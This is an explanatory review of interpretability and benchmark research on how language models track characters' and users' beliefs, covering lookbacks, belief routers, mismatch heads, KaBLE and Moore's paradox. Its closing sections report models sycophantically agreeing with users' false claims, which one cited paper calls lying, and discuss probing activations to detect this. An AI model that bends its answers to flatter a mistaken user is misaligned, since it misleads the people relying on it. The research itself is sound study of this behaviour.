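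Bortoletto and colleagues had more success than Zhu and colleagues when they steered with the average difference between positive and negative examples of belief attribution. The share of stories that Llama-2-13B-chat got right in both versions rose from 47% to 91%. Accuracy rose on true as well as false beliefs, so the model wasn't just assuming more often that characters were ignorant. But scores also rose on control stories in which the interrupting event changes nothing (a musician starts playing while Noor makes the coffee), so some of the improvement may come from answering this type of question better in general.

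### How a lookback works

Probing and steering don't show the steps a model takes between reading a story and answering a question about it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced these steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their main example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the story doesn't say that either character sees what the other does. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

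As it processes the story, the model labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob is character 1, the bottle is container 1 and beer is drink 1. Carla is character 2, the cup is container 2 and coffee is drink 2.

The model binds each character to a container and a drink. It stores copies of "character 1" and "container 1" next to "drink 1" at the word "beer", and copies of "character 2" and "container 2" next to "drink 2" at the word "coffee".

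The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies the labels "character 1" and "container 1" to the last token before the answer. These match the labels stored at "beer", so the model retrieves "drink 1".

**Fetching the word.** The label "drink 1" then leads back to the word "beer", which becomes the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback. The model puts the same label in two places, one beside the information it may need (the address) and one where it will need it (the pointer). An attention head does the matching. It computes a list of numbers *q* from the token with the pointer and a list *k* from each earlier token, and attends to each earlier token in proportion to

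exp(*q·k* / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the lists. The product *q·k* is large where the pointer matches the address, so the head copies information mostly from that token.

The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment in which the model gives an answer that is wrong for both stories. In the original story, beer is the first drink and coffee, the correct answer, is the second. The other story uses different drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so that the correct answer is its first drink, tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from the model's run on the tea story into its run on the original. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", as expected if they held the word itself, but copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer". The tea story doesn't mention beer, so the copied activations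 can't have held that word. They held something like "drink 1", which is beer in the original story.

Similar swaps at other tokens gave the approximate layers for each step:

| Layers | Where | What the activations hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | The characters and containers | Their labels |
| 33–38 | Each drink | The labels of its character and container, and its own |
| 34–52 | The last token | The label of the right drink |
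| After 56 | The last token | The drink itself |

This explains how the model can have read about the coffee without attributing that knowledge to Bob. If the question is what Bob believes the *cup* contains, the labels are "character 1" and "container 2", and no drink has that combination. Information about the coffee is still in the activations, but Bob's label doesn't lead to it, so the model answers "unknown", as its instructions require.

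If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know about the coffee. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates another label at the sentence about who can see whom. When it processes the question, it uses this label in a further lookback to retrieve information about Carla and add it to what Bob knows.

Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying activations from a story in which the character could see into one in which the character couldn't. Copying them at the sentence about seeing changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and copying them at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In between, neither was enough alone, but copying both worked throughout. This fits a lookback between layers 24 and 31, because changing only the address or only the pointer would leave the two mismatched. They think the lookback retrieves Carla's label, partly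 because the mechanism breaks when they stop the model from attending to the sentence about her action, but they couldn't confirm this with only two characters.

The same steps were found in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. All three models do well on these stories, and the swaps used 80 examples that the model had answered correctly. The experiments therefore help explain why models succeed but provide little evidence about why they fail. With three characters, all three models still succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none consistently solved the version in which characters could see others.

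The stories about Bob and Carla also mostly test whether a character knows something, not whether he holds a false belief. A smaller set of experiments covers false beliefs, using BigToM, the benchmark with Noor's story. There the model followed similar steps at similar layers but stored the labels in different parts of its activations. A tool built to read the labels in one kind of story might not work on another, even if the model follows the same steps in both.

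### One slot for the value, another part for the question

Steele and colleagues studied sentences that contain both a belief and a conflicting fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red." A capable model answers "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it is. It could store beliefs and facts in different formats, or it could store both colours in the same way and separate them only when it processes the question.

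To test this, Steele and colleagues took the small component that controls the colour in answers about Anna's belief and used it to change answers about the cup's real colour. If the models used a special format for beliefs, this should have failed. Instead, the effect on the other kind of question was 95% as strong in Qwen2.5-14B and 89% as strong in Mistral-7B. (They give the overall range as 89–95%, although OLMo-2-7B averaged 87% over the two directions.) They call the component a value slot because it holds a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact.

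The model chooses between a character's belief and the facts when it processes the question. In one example, a cup is red but a character believes it is blue, and the models usually complete the sentence "The cup is" with "red". Steele and colleagues replaced a small component of the activations at the last token of that unfinished sentence with the same component from another text, such as one in which somebody believes that a hat is green. If the component carried a colour, the answer would become "green". In every case the model instead gave the colour that the character in the original text believed, which here is blue. The component carried something like "answer with the belief", and Steele and colleagues call it a router.

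A separate "reality router" selects the facts. Using either router for the other's job had at most 28% of the normal effect. The model also seems to rely on both routers in ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, deleting the belief router reduced accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, and deleting the reality router reduced accuracy on the facts from 100% to 2%. Deleting a random component of the same size made almost no difference.

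A probe can detect a distinction in a model's activations without locating the mechanism that uses it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word classified perfectly whether the colour belonged to a belief or a fact, yet the slot at that word controlled both kinds of answer alike. The mechanism that kept them apart was elsewhere. The same could be true of the heads that predicted Noor's belief, although steering those heads did change the answers.

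A value can reach the slot either because the text states the belief or because the model infers it from what the character saw. To test inferred beliefs, Steele and colleagues used their stories about two painters and an observer who sees only one of them. When they changed which painter the observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, an extra sentence about what the character could see never changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer, and it changed Mistral-7B's in 5% of cases. This test edits the text, so it shows that the model takes account of what the observer saw, but not which part of the model does so.

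Stated and inferred beliefs largely share the slot. In models without instruction tuning, the component that controlled one kind had 74% to 97% of its usual effect on the other. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the component for stated beliefs had only 47% of its usual effect on inferred ones, though the component for inferred beliefs had 89% of its usual effect on stated ones. The distinction between stated and inferred beliefs matters for assistants because one user may write that Python lists are linked lists, while another may reveal the same belief only by working hard to avoid indexing.

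A character's stated belief can also conflict with the evidence. Steele and colleagues tested this in GPT-4o-mini, examining only its answers. The text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, and then someone repainted the object. If she saw the repainting, the model usually answered that she believed the object was the new colour (91%). If she didn't see it, the model usually answered with the old colour (84%). When the text restated her original belief after she had seen the repainting, the model answered with the old colour every time.

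The 7B models were sometimes unreliable on these sentences. Qwen2.5-7B passed the accuracy checks for both kinds of question on only one of five samples, though the slot worked similarly in all five. Qwen2.5-14B passed on every sample. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), a companion paper by the same researchers, extends the account to fictional, counterfactual and past situations. If that holds up, the slot and router serve any text that describes something other than the present facts, including beliefs.

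### Heads that detect a mismatch

Sahin and colleagues looked for general machinery more directly, by comparing false beliefs with two tasks that involve no minds:

| Task | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck and leaves before Bob moves it | Alice sees Bob move it |
| Photograph | Someone photographs the truck before Bob moves it | Someone photographs it afterwards |
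| Python | `b = a.copy()`, then an item in `a` changes | `b = a`, then an item in `a` changes |

If `a` is a list in Python, `b = a` makes `b` a second name for that list, so a change to `a` also appears in `b`. Writing `b = a.copy()` instead makes a separate list, which keeps the old values when `a` changes. The model has to predict where Alice would look for the truck, where the photograph shows it, or what `b` contains.

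For each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Sahin and colleagues copied the head's output from one prompt into another and measured how much the log odds between the two possible answers changed. Some pairs of prompts had the same correct answer but differed in whether the record was out of date. For example, the truck could leave Elm Avenue without Alice noticing or arrive there while she watched, and she would go to Elm Avenue in both cases. Other pairs differed only in the answer, and others differed in both.

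The heads that responded to a mismatch were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the heads that retrieved the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. When both the mismatch and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when only one of them changed. Across all heads, this sum correlated with the measured effects at *r* = 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the mismatch effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. So the model seems to handle false beliefs by combining two fairly separate steps. The results for Gemma-2-27B-it were nearly the same.

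Mostly the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for Python and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs (0.87 and 0.76 if negative effects are not counted as zero). It is a little surprising that the pattern for Alice's belief is closer to the one for a copied list than to the one for a photograph. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has merely memorised Sally-Anne stories.

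The same heads could still send a different signal in each task. Sahin and colleagues therefore took the average difference between out-of-date and up-to-date records in one task and used it to steer 22 of the heads in another. The table gives the effect as a percentage of what the task's own signal achieved:

| Questions about | Signal from beliefs | Signal from photographs | Signal from Python |
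|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

A signal from photographs changed answers about Alice at least as well as a signal from other stories about beliefs. The effects were large. On belief questions, the Python signal moved the log odds by 15.6, enough to reverse even a very confident answer. Transfer to photographs and Python was weaker, but Sahin and colleagues had chosen the 22 heads for their role in the belief task, and the other tasks may depend partly on different heads.

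In false-belief stories, the later heads mostly attend to the old location. When the researchers subtracted the mismatch signal just before these heads, attention moved towards the current location. Adding the signal to true-belief stories moved attention the other way. These shifts in attention accounted for only part of the change in the answers, so the signal probably also affects them in some other way.

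### Do the accounts fit together?

The studies broadly agree that the model stores information where it appears in the text and works out which piece to retrieve when it reaches the question. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mismatch signal selects either the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves the selected value. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they haven't tested this in the attention heads. The connection should be testable, because Sahin and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues both studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

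Two studies appear to disagree about how many switches control whether a model answers from a character's belief or from reality. Steele and colleagues found separate routers for belief and reality, and changing one hardly affected the other. Sahin and colleagues could shift the answer either way with a single direction. Adding it moved the answer towards the object's old location, and subtracting it moved the answer towards the current one.

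I think the two experiments probably measure different things.

 

Steele and colleagues varied whether the question was about what Anna thinks or what is true. Sahin and colleagues always asked about Alice and varied whether her information was current. A model has to handle both, first registering that the question is about Alice and then working out whether she missed anything. Neither group tested whether the belief router also changes the mismatch signal, which would show how the two are related.

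The accounts also leave open how reliably a model connects a mismatch to the right person. Rivière and Jones (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked models about the character who moves the object and so always knows where it is. OLMo-2 13B's answers still changed with what the *other* character knew. Verbs such as "thinks" also made false-belief answers more likely, even when the belief was true. GPT-3.5 made a similar mistake about Mark and the cat.

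A signal that meant only "somebody's information is out of date" would produce this kind of error. The labels that Prakash and colleagues found could prevent it because they identify the character, but not every model uses them well. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo-2 13B got only 52% of the Bob and Carla questions right when the stories involved no seeing, and 36% when they did. The stories used by Sahin and colleagues have only one belief to track at a time, so their results can't settle the matter. They list stories with several believers as future work.

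### Does a mismatch detector count as theory of mind?

A model may pass the Sally-Anne task without representing anything specific to minds if it treats Alice's belief as one more out-of-date record, like a photograph or a copied Python list, neither of which has a point of view. In people, one brain region (the right temporoparietal junction) responds more to false beliefs than to the same content in photographs or maps. Many researchers take this as a sign of specialised machinery, though some dispute it. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the models, but say they may have missed it.

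Theory of mind is an ability, and general-purpose parts can support it. People need memory and language to follow the Sally-Anne story, but that doesn't mean they lack a theory of mind. If a model reliably predicted what people believe, want and do, it would matter little to a user whether some of the same attention heads also kept track of Python lists.

The detector only registers that a record no longer matches the world. A photograph doesn't change, but Alice may hear from a friend that the truck has moved, guess it from an empty parking space, or go somewhere else because she no longer wants tacos. Sahin and colleagues didn't test repeated updates, desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs. The detector is best seen as one component of theory of mind, and there is much less evidence for the other components.

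### From Anna to the user

None of these experiments shows whether the same mechanisms track a user in a chat. Other researchers have probed models for users' traits and looked inside models that agree with mistaken users, but linking those findings to lookbacks, routers or mismatch heads would require a separate test.

There is reason to expect these mechanisms to work differently when the model has to recall the facts from training instead of reading them in the text. A lookback retrieves information from an earlier token, but when a user writes that Python lists are linked lists, no earlier token contains the correct word, "array". Steele and colleagues always put both colours in the text, so their reality router may only select among things the model has just read, and not help it recall what it learned in training.

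CPython's lists have always been arrays, so the user's belief was also wrong from the start, whereas Alice was right about the truck until Bob moved it. The mismatch heads respond when a record keeps its old value after a change, and it isn't clear that they would respond to a belief that was never true. The example of Anna's cup is closer to the user's case, because the text states a belief and a conflicting fact. But the text names Anna and reports her belief in the third person. Users mostly state their beliefs as facts, without "I believe", so the model has to attribute the claim to whoever wrote the message.

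*BASIS* (2026), a benchmark of interactive tasks with users who hold mistaken beliefs, found that a model could solve the task correctly without accurately inferring what the user believed. Prompting models to consider the user's mental state generally improved their solutions, but their scores for inferring the user's belief were harder to improve. The benchmark doesn't examine activations, so it can't show whether a model failed to represent the user's belief or represented it but didn't use it.

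Researchers could reuse the method of Steele and colleagues to test directly whether the belief router works for users as well as characters. They would use sentences about Anna's cup to find the router, then insert it while the model answers "How does CPython store a list?" after the user's message. If the answer changed from "an array" to "a linked list", the router would work for users too. If nothing changed, they could search for a separate router using messages from users with different misconceptions. They could then delete that router and check whether the model stops reporting what the user believes but still answers questions about Python correctly.

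## Can an assistant acknowledge a user's false belief without sharing it?

Suppose a user writes: "I believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Do I believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?" Many language models answer "no". The belief is false, but the right answer is "yes", because the question is about what the user believes and the user has just stated it.

This task, called belief confirmation, is to report correctly that a user holds a belief they have stated, whether or not it is true. It concerns the user, unlike the stories about Sally and Sam, and should be much easier because the model only has to repeat what the user said. A model that fails substitutes its own belief for the user's, which is the opposite error to sycophancy.

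### The KaBLE benchmark

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, the Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation. According to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025), the researchers collected 500 true statements from ten subject areas, including history and medicine, and altered key details to make 500 false ones. They then put each statement into 13 templates, producing 13,000 questions. In the belief-confirmation template, the model chooses between "Yes", "No" and "Undeterminable", and only "Yes" is correct. In other templates, the question is whether the statement is true, or whether James or Mary believes it after the text has said so.

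The final version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models. According to Dolan, GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of users' true beliefs but only 64.4% of their false ones. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before it answers, acknowledged over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones.

The models did much better when the believer was someone else. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives the average drop from true beliefs to false ones, counting GPT-4o and everything released after it as newer:

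| | "I believe that…" | "Mary believes that…" |
|---|---|---|
| Older models | 38.6% | 15.5% |
| Newer models | 34.3% | 1.6% |

Newer models now rarely fail to acknowledge that another person holds a false belief, but they fail to acknowledge the user's false beliefs nearly as often as older models did. They correctly confirmed that the person held the belief in 95% of cases when it was someone else's and 62.6% when it was the user's.

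The models attribute many false beliefs to Mary, so their failure can't come from lacking the concept of a false belief. They also usually know the facts. When asked only whether a statement was true, newer models judged 91.5% of the false statements correctly. A model that didn't know the facts about knuckles would have no reason to answer "no" to the user.

A model can score well on true beliefs just by judging whether the statement is true, so the high scores there are less impressive than they look. Under the scoring rules that Suzgun and colleagues list, the right answer is also "yes" in all five templates that test whether a model can confirm or attribute a belief, so a model that agreed with everything would get full marks on them. This makes a high score hard to interpret, but a low score is more informative because the model failed questions it could have passed by always answering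 "yes".

Small changes in wording also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 94.2% of false beliefs, but only 63.6% when the question was "Do I *really* believe that…?" The word "really" invites some doubt, and for this template Suzgun and colleagues accept "Undeterminable" as well as "Yes". Its score still fell by about 30 points, so the model often told users flatly that they didn't believe what they had just said they believed.

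### Which question is the model answering?

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, argue that the models confuse two tasks. The user wants to know whether they believe something, and the model answers whether it is true. Nguyen and Salim tested ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used KaBLE's 1,000 statements and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, such as "suppose", "was told" and "am 80% confident". For each one they measured a gap, the accuracy on true claims minus the accuracy on false claims:

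| The user says | Average gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that…" | +50 |
| "I am certain that…" | +49 |
| "I believe that…" | +28 |
| "I seriously doubt that…" | −14 |

A model has some grounds for denying that a user "vaguely remembers" a false claim, because in ordinary English people can only remember things that really happened. It has no such grounds with "believe" or "am certain", since people can believe or be certain of things that are false.

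The negative gap for "seriously doubt" suggests a small change to the diagnosis. If the models were just answering whether the claim is true, they would say "yes" to true claims and "no" to false ones, and the gap would be positive here too. Instead, they did worse when the user doubted something true. They seem to be judging whether the user is *right*. Someone who doubts a true claim is mistaken, as is someone who believes a false one, and in both cases the models tended to deny the attitude that the user had expressed. (Doubt may also confuse them for other reasons, as they got only 54% of these questions right for true claims and 69% for false ones.)

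A user's strong confidence can also trigger the error. The five largest models were at least 73% accurate when the user claimed 0% to 80% confidence. At 100%, their accuracy dropped by 18 to 48 points on false claims but hardly changed on true ones.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. With "believe", Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs and Llama 3.3 70B confirmed 93%, close to its score in the original study. Qwen 3.5 27B confirmed 85%, but Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B confirmed 33%. The latter is larger but uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. An assistant might therefore make this error almost never or most of the time, depending on which open model it is built on.

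### Evidence that fact-checking causes the errors

Nguyen and Salim first examined the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. They had another language model sort 9,000 of these reasoning traces by main strategy, and its labels agreed well with their own on a sample. In 42.9% of the traces, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, these traces led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest.

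In one example, the user supposes that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B first describes the question as being about whether the statement is true. It correctly points out that the pope was Urban II and that the Holy Land was under Muslim rule, but its answer, "no", is wrong because the user did suppose the statement.

The traces alone can't show that fact-checking causes the errors, since some prompts might make a model both more likely to check the facts and more likely to answer wrongly. Nguyen and Salim therefore added one sentence to the prompt that required, permitted or forbade fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of false claims for which the models answered correctly, averaged over all ten:

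| The user's words | No extra instruction | Must fact-check | May fact-check | Must not fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose", "am certain" | 48.3 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4 | 25.0 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0 | 36.0 | 59.1 | 81.5 |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1 | 61.2 | 72.0 | 80.6 |

For every kind of wording, accuracy moved in the direction the fact-checking explanation predicts. Some changes were large. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B went from acknowledging 33% of false beliefs to acknowledging 96% when the prompt forbade fact-checking.

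However, the sentence that forbids fact-checking also reminds the model that the question is about the user's stated belief, and part of the gain may come from this reminder. The sentence that merely permits fact-checking also mentions the user's belief, and it helped a little. The reminder can't be the whole explanation, since the sentence that requires fact-checking includes it too and made things worse.

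A more serious problem is that the right answer is always "yes". Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different positions in the list of options, and the results barely changed, so the models don't simply prefer option A. But an instruction that made the models more agreeable would also raise their scores. Questions whose right answer is "no" would test for this, such as "I believe that Python lists are linked lists. Do I believe that Python lists are arrays?"

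Nguyen and Salim also looked inside the models. In all ten, the last token of the prompt paid more attention to a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. They then reduced this attention while the model wrote its answer, by adding a negative number *α* to the attention score between each new token and each token of the claim:

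new score = old score + *α*

With *α* = −2, each token of the claim keeps only about 14% of its weight relative to the rest of the text.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59% to 71%. When the question was "Is it true that…?", accuracy on the same kind of claim fell only slightly, from 83% to 80%. The second question serves as a control, because a model that had simply become more inclined to say "yes" would also have started calling false claims true.

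The intervention did little for eight of the other models and made Llama 3.2 3B slightly worse. Gemma 3 27B had almost no room to improve, but Qwen 3.5 4B was right only 58% of the time with or without the intervention. One possible reason is that other tokens in the prompt already contain information about the claim, so the model can still use it without attending to the claim directly. The attention result therefore supports the fact-checking explanation in one model but does not settle it for the others.

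### A missing ability or a habit of correcting?

The KaBLE study's senior author, James Zou, told Dolan that the results suggest models "do not have a good mental model of the users". On this reading, the models lack an ability they need to represent what a user believes. Nguyen and Salim think that the models have this ability and that fact-checking overrides it.

The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for this task. The models could attribute false beliefs to Mary, and most of them could attribute false beliefs to the user after one extra sentence of instruction. A single sentence is unlikely to have supplied a missing ability. But the smallest models may lack part of this ability. Llama 3.2 3B confirmed only 66% of false beliefs even when the prompt forbade fact-checking.

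Psychologists have a similar dispute about children. Children under four often reject the sentence "John thinks that giraffes have stripes" because giraffes don't have stripes. Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz (2017, *LL&D*) argue that these children understand the word "thinks" but misjudge the point of the sentence. Adults often use such sentences to talk about the world. For example, someone who says "I think the stove is still hot" is usually warning others about the stove, not describing their own mind. The children did better when the experimenters made beliefs more prominent in the context.

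Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, applies the same idea to the Sally-Anne task. Westra argues that young children can represent Sally's belief but don't expect people to talk about beliefs, so they take the question to be about where the marble is. In an experiment by Hansen that Westra cites, children did much better if the experimenter first told them that they both knew where the marble was and then asked where Sally *thinks* it is. The instruction not to fact-check may help models for a similar reason, since it also makes clear that the question isn't about the facts.

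This could also explain why models do worse with "I" than with "Mary". People often use "I believe" to soften a claim about the world, and a good listener responds to the claim. "Mary believes" is more often a report about Mary. Training probably adds to the difference, because developers train assistants to be accurate and to correct mistakes made by the user, who isn't Mary. Dolan reports that Suzgun and colleagues also suspect that training biases models towards correction.

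Even if the assistant has this ability, it is of limited use to people who don't know they have to ask for it. A developer could add the instruction to every conversation, but as Nguyen and Salim point out, it might suppress corrections that users need. They tested the instruction only on single questions, so its effect over a long conversation is unknown.

The strongest assistants of late 2026 may handle belief confirmation better. The 24 models in the KaBLE study include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are well over a year old, and Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. On FANToM, the test with Kailey and the golden retriever, GPT-5.5 got 67.4% of the question sets entirely right, still below the human score. But the largest failures in KaBLE concerned the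 user's own beliefs, which FANToM doesn't cover.

### Is a correction sometimes the better reply?

People rarely state a belief and then immediately ask whether they hold it. A listener might reasonably take the question to mean something else, such as "Am I right about this?" The KaBLE scores therefore don't show how often an assistant would misreport a user's belief in ordinary use.

More natural versions of the question exist. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth and asks for more context, but doesn't give him the figure. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT fails this way. Still, a user could easily ask something similar when they want an assistant to keep notes or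 remind them what they thought at the start of a project. A tutor also has to know what a student believes to explain where the student went wrong.

A correction is often what the user needs, and confirming a belief doesn't get in the way of it. The assistant could reply:

> Yes, that's what you told me. Cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, though, so you don't have to stop on that account.

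The first sentence is about the user and the second is about knuckles, and both are true. The second sentence can't earn credit on KaBLE, because the model has to choose a single option. But the format doesn't force the model to choose between honesty and tact, because "Yes" is the accurate answer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School recommends that assistants follow the same order, first registering what the speaker believes and then checking the fact if appropriate.

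The correction matters most when a belief is frightening or dangerous. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) includes a model reply to a user who thinks that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The reply acknowledges that the user is scared and explains that people under stress can feel targeted. It also says plainly that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." Replying only "Yes, you believe that" would be accurate but a poor way to help.

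OpenAI says that it trains its models to avoid "affirming ungrounded beliefs", while Suzgun and colleagues criticize models for failing to "affirm" false ones. OpenAI means that the model shouldn't agree that aircraft steal thoughts, while Suzgun and colleagues mean that it should agree that the user thinks so. Training a model not to endorse false claims could also discourage it from acknowledging that the user believes them, if it learns to say "no" whenever a false claim comes up. Nobody has shown that this causes the errors, but it would fit the difference in how models handle the user's false beliefs and Mary's.

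### When the user doesn't say "I believe"

In KaBLE, the user explicitly says that they believe each claim. The Python user only asserted that lists are linked lists, so an assistant that attributes this belief to them has to assume that people generally believe what they assert.

In 1942, the philosopher G. E. Moore described a puzzle that can be used to test whether models connect asserting something with believing it. The puzzle concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing. But nobody can sensibly say the sentence, because someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it.

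In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and eleven open models sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that," spoken by a character called Robin. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. In one version, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adds her own comment, so she isn't claiming that the gate is closed. The share of the models' answers that accepted the sentence then rose by 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it, far more than for the control sentences.

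Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reach these judgements by reasoning about Robin. They asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in a given situation. Separately, they asked which situations she might be in, given what she said. The two sets of answers should fit together by Bayes' rule:

P(situation | sentence) ∝ P(situation) × P(sentence | situation)

If Robin would never say a sentence in some situation, hearing it should rule that situation out.

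Most models interpreted statements in ways that conflicted with their own predictions of what a speaker would say. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, but it frightens her and she believes that it isn't. Haiku, the Gemma models and most of the Qwen models expected her to say that the skywalk is unsafe, and never "It is safe, but I don't believe that." Yet when given that sentence, they treated her situation as a possible explanation for it. With reasoning on, the models in each family kept between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own predictions should have ruled out as explanations, compared with between 2% and 34% without reasoning.

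The reasoning traces suggest that the models applied a learned rule. In 70% of the traces where the sentence came without context, the models named Moore's paradox or stated that a sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. None of the traces showed a model reasoning from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could say.

The mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues count any probability below a cut-off as "never", and that cut-off ranges from 4% to 15% depending on the model. Suppose that Robin would say the odd sentence 3% of the time on the skywalk and 0.1% of the time in each of eleven other, equally likely situations (these figures are invented). A listener who hears it should be about 73% sure that she is on the skywalk, even though 3% is below every model's cut-off. Some of the mismatch could therefore be sound reasoning about an unlikely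 remark.

A memorized rule that people believe what they assert would work for the Python user, who is sincere but wrong. It would be less reliable for someone who is quoting a colleague, arguing a position they don't hold, or testing the assistant. Because Robin is a character, the study also doesn't show whether models apply the rule to their users. KaBLE could test this by adding a template without the words "I believe": "Python lists are linked lists. Do I believe that Python lists are linked lists?"

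## When an assistant agrees with a mistaken user, has it lost its own belief?

Suppose the assistant tells the Python user that linked lists are slow and explains how to convert one. With no user in the prompt, the same model answers that CPython stores a list as an array. The user's message might have changed what the model treats as true while it answers, or the model might still represent lists as arrays but go along with the user's mistake.

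If the model still represents the truth when it agrees with a mistaken user, a developer could read it from the activations and flag the reply. If the representation itself has changed, that check won't work, and the model has to get better at weighing what users tell it. The evidence so far leans towards the belief itself changing, but only while the user's opinion is in the prompt.

Asking the question again without the user doesn't show whether the model lost its belief or kept it while agreeing. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes such a check on two models that had given in to users' false assumptions. When shown each false assumption beside its correction, with no conversation, the models picked the correction over 98% of the time, and over 95% of the time in cases where they had given in on the first turn. The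 models therefore had the relevant knowledge, but both possibilities predict that a model will answer correctly when the user is absent.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses a similar comparison to collect examples of "sycophantic lying". A model answers a science or mathematics question, then answers it again for a user who claims, for instance, a PhD from Berkeley and states a preferred answer. The examples come in pairs with the same biography and question but different preferred answers. Calling the changed answers lies assumes that the model still believes its first answer, which a changed answer alone can't show.

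A better test is to examine the model while the user's opinion is still in the prompt. Researchers could train a linear probe to tell true statements from false ones on neutral questions, then apply it when the model agrees with the user. If the probe still marks "array" as true, the model represents the truth despite its answer. If it now marks "linked list" as true, the belief has changed. The probe would have to work equally well in both settings, which is hard to guarantee. An easier test is to change who will see the answer. If the model agrees only to be polite, it should stop when the user won't see what it says.

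### Following the answer through the layers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects to seven open models from different families, each with about 7 billion parameters. In one version, the user always began by suggesting a wrong answer, as in "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. Not all of these answers were abandoned beliefs, because the figure includes questions that a model would have got wrong anyway, and a model that guessed at random would agree with the user a quarter of the time.

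Whether users introduced themselves as beginners, as fairly experienced or as experts changed no model's agreement rate by more than 4.4%. Wording the claim as "I believe" rather than "they believe" had a larger effect, raising agreement by 13.6% on average. The first person also led to more errors in KaBLE, where models denied that the user held a stated false belief far more often than they denied that Mary held one.

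To see where the shift happens, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that takes the activations at an intermediate layer and converts them into an answer as if the model stopped there. This gives each option a score *l*, which they rescaled to run from 0 for the least favoured option to 1 for the most favoured:

score of option *x* = (*l*ₓ − lowest *l*) / (highest *l* − lowest *l*)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer stood out in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no opinion, but the user's answer pulled ahead if the prompt included the user's opinion.

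If the model had first worked out the right answer and then suppressed it, the right answer's score should have risen and then fallen. Instead, the model never strongly favoured it. Despite the paper's title, the model seems more likely to have never reached the truth than to have overridden it. But the logit lens shows only what the model is inclined to say, so it would miss a truth stored in a form that doesn't feed into the answer.

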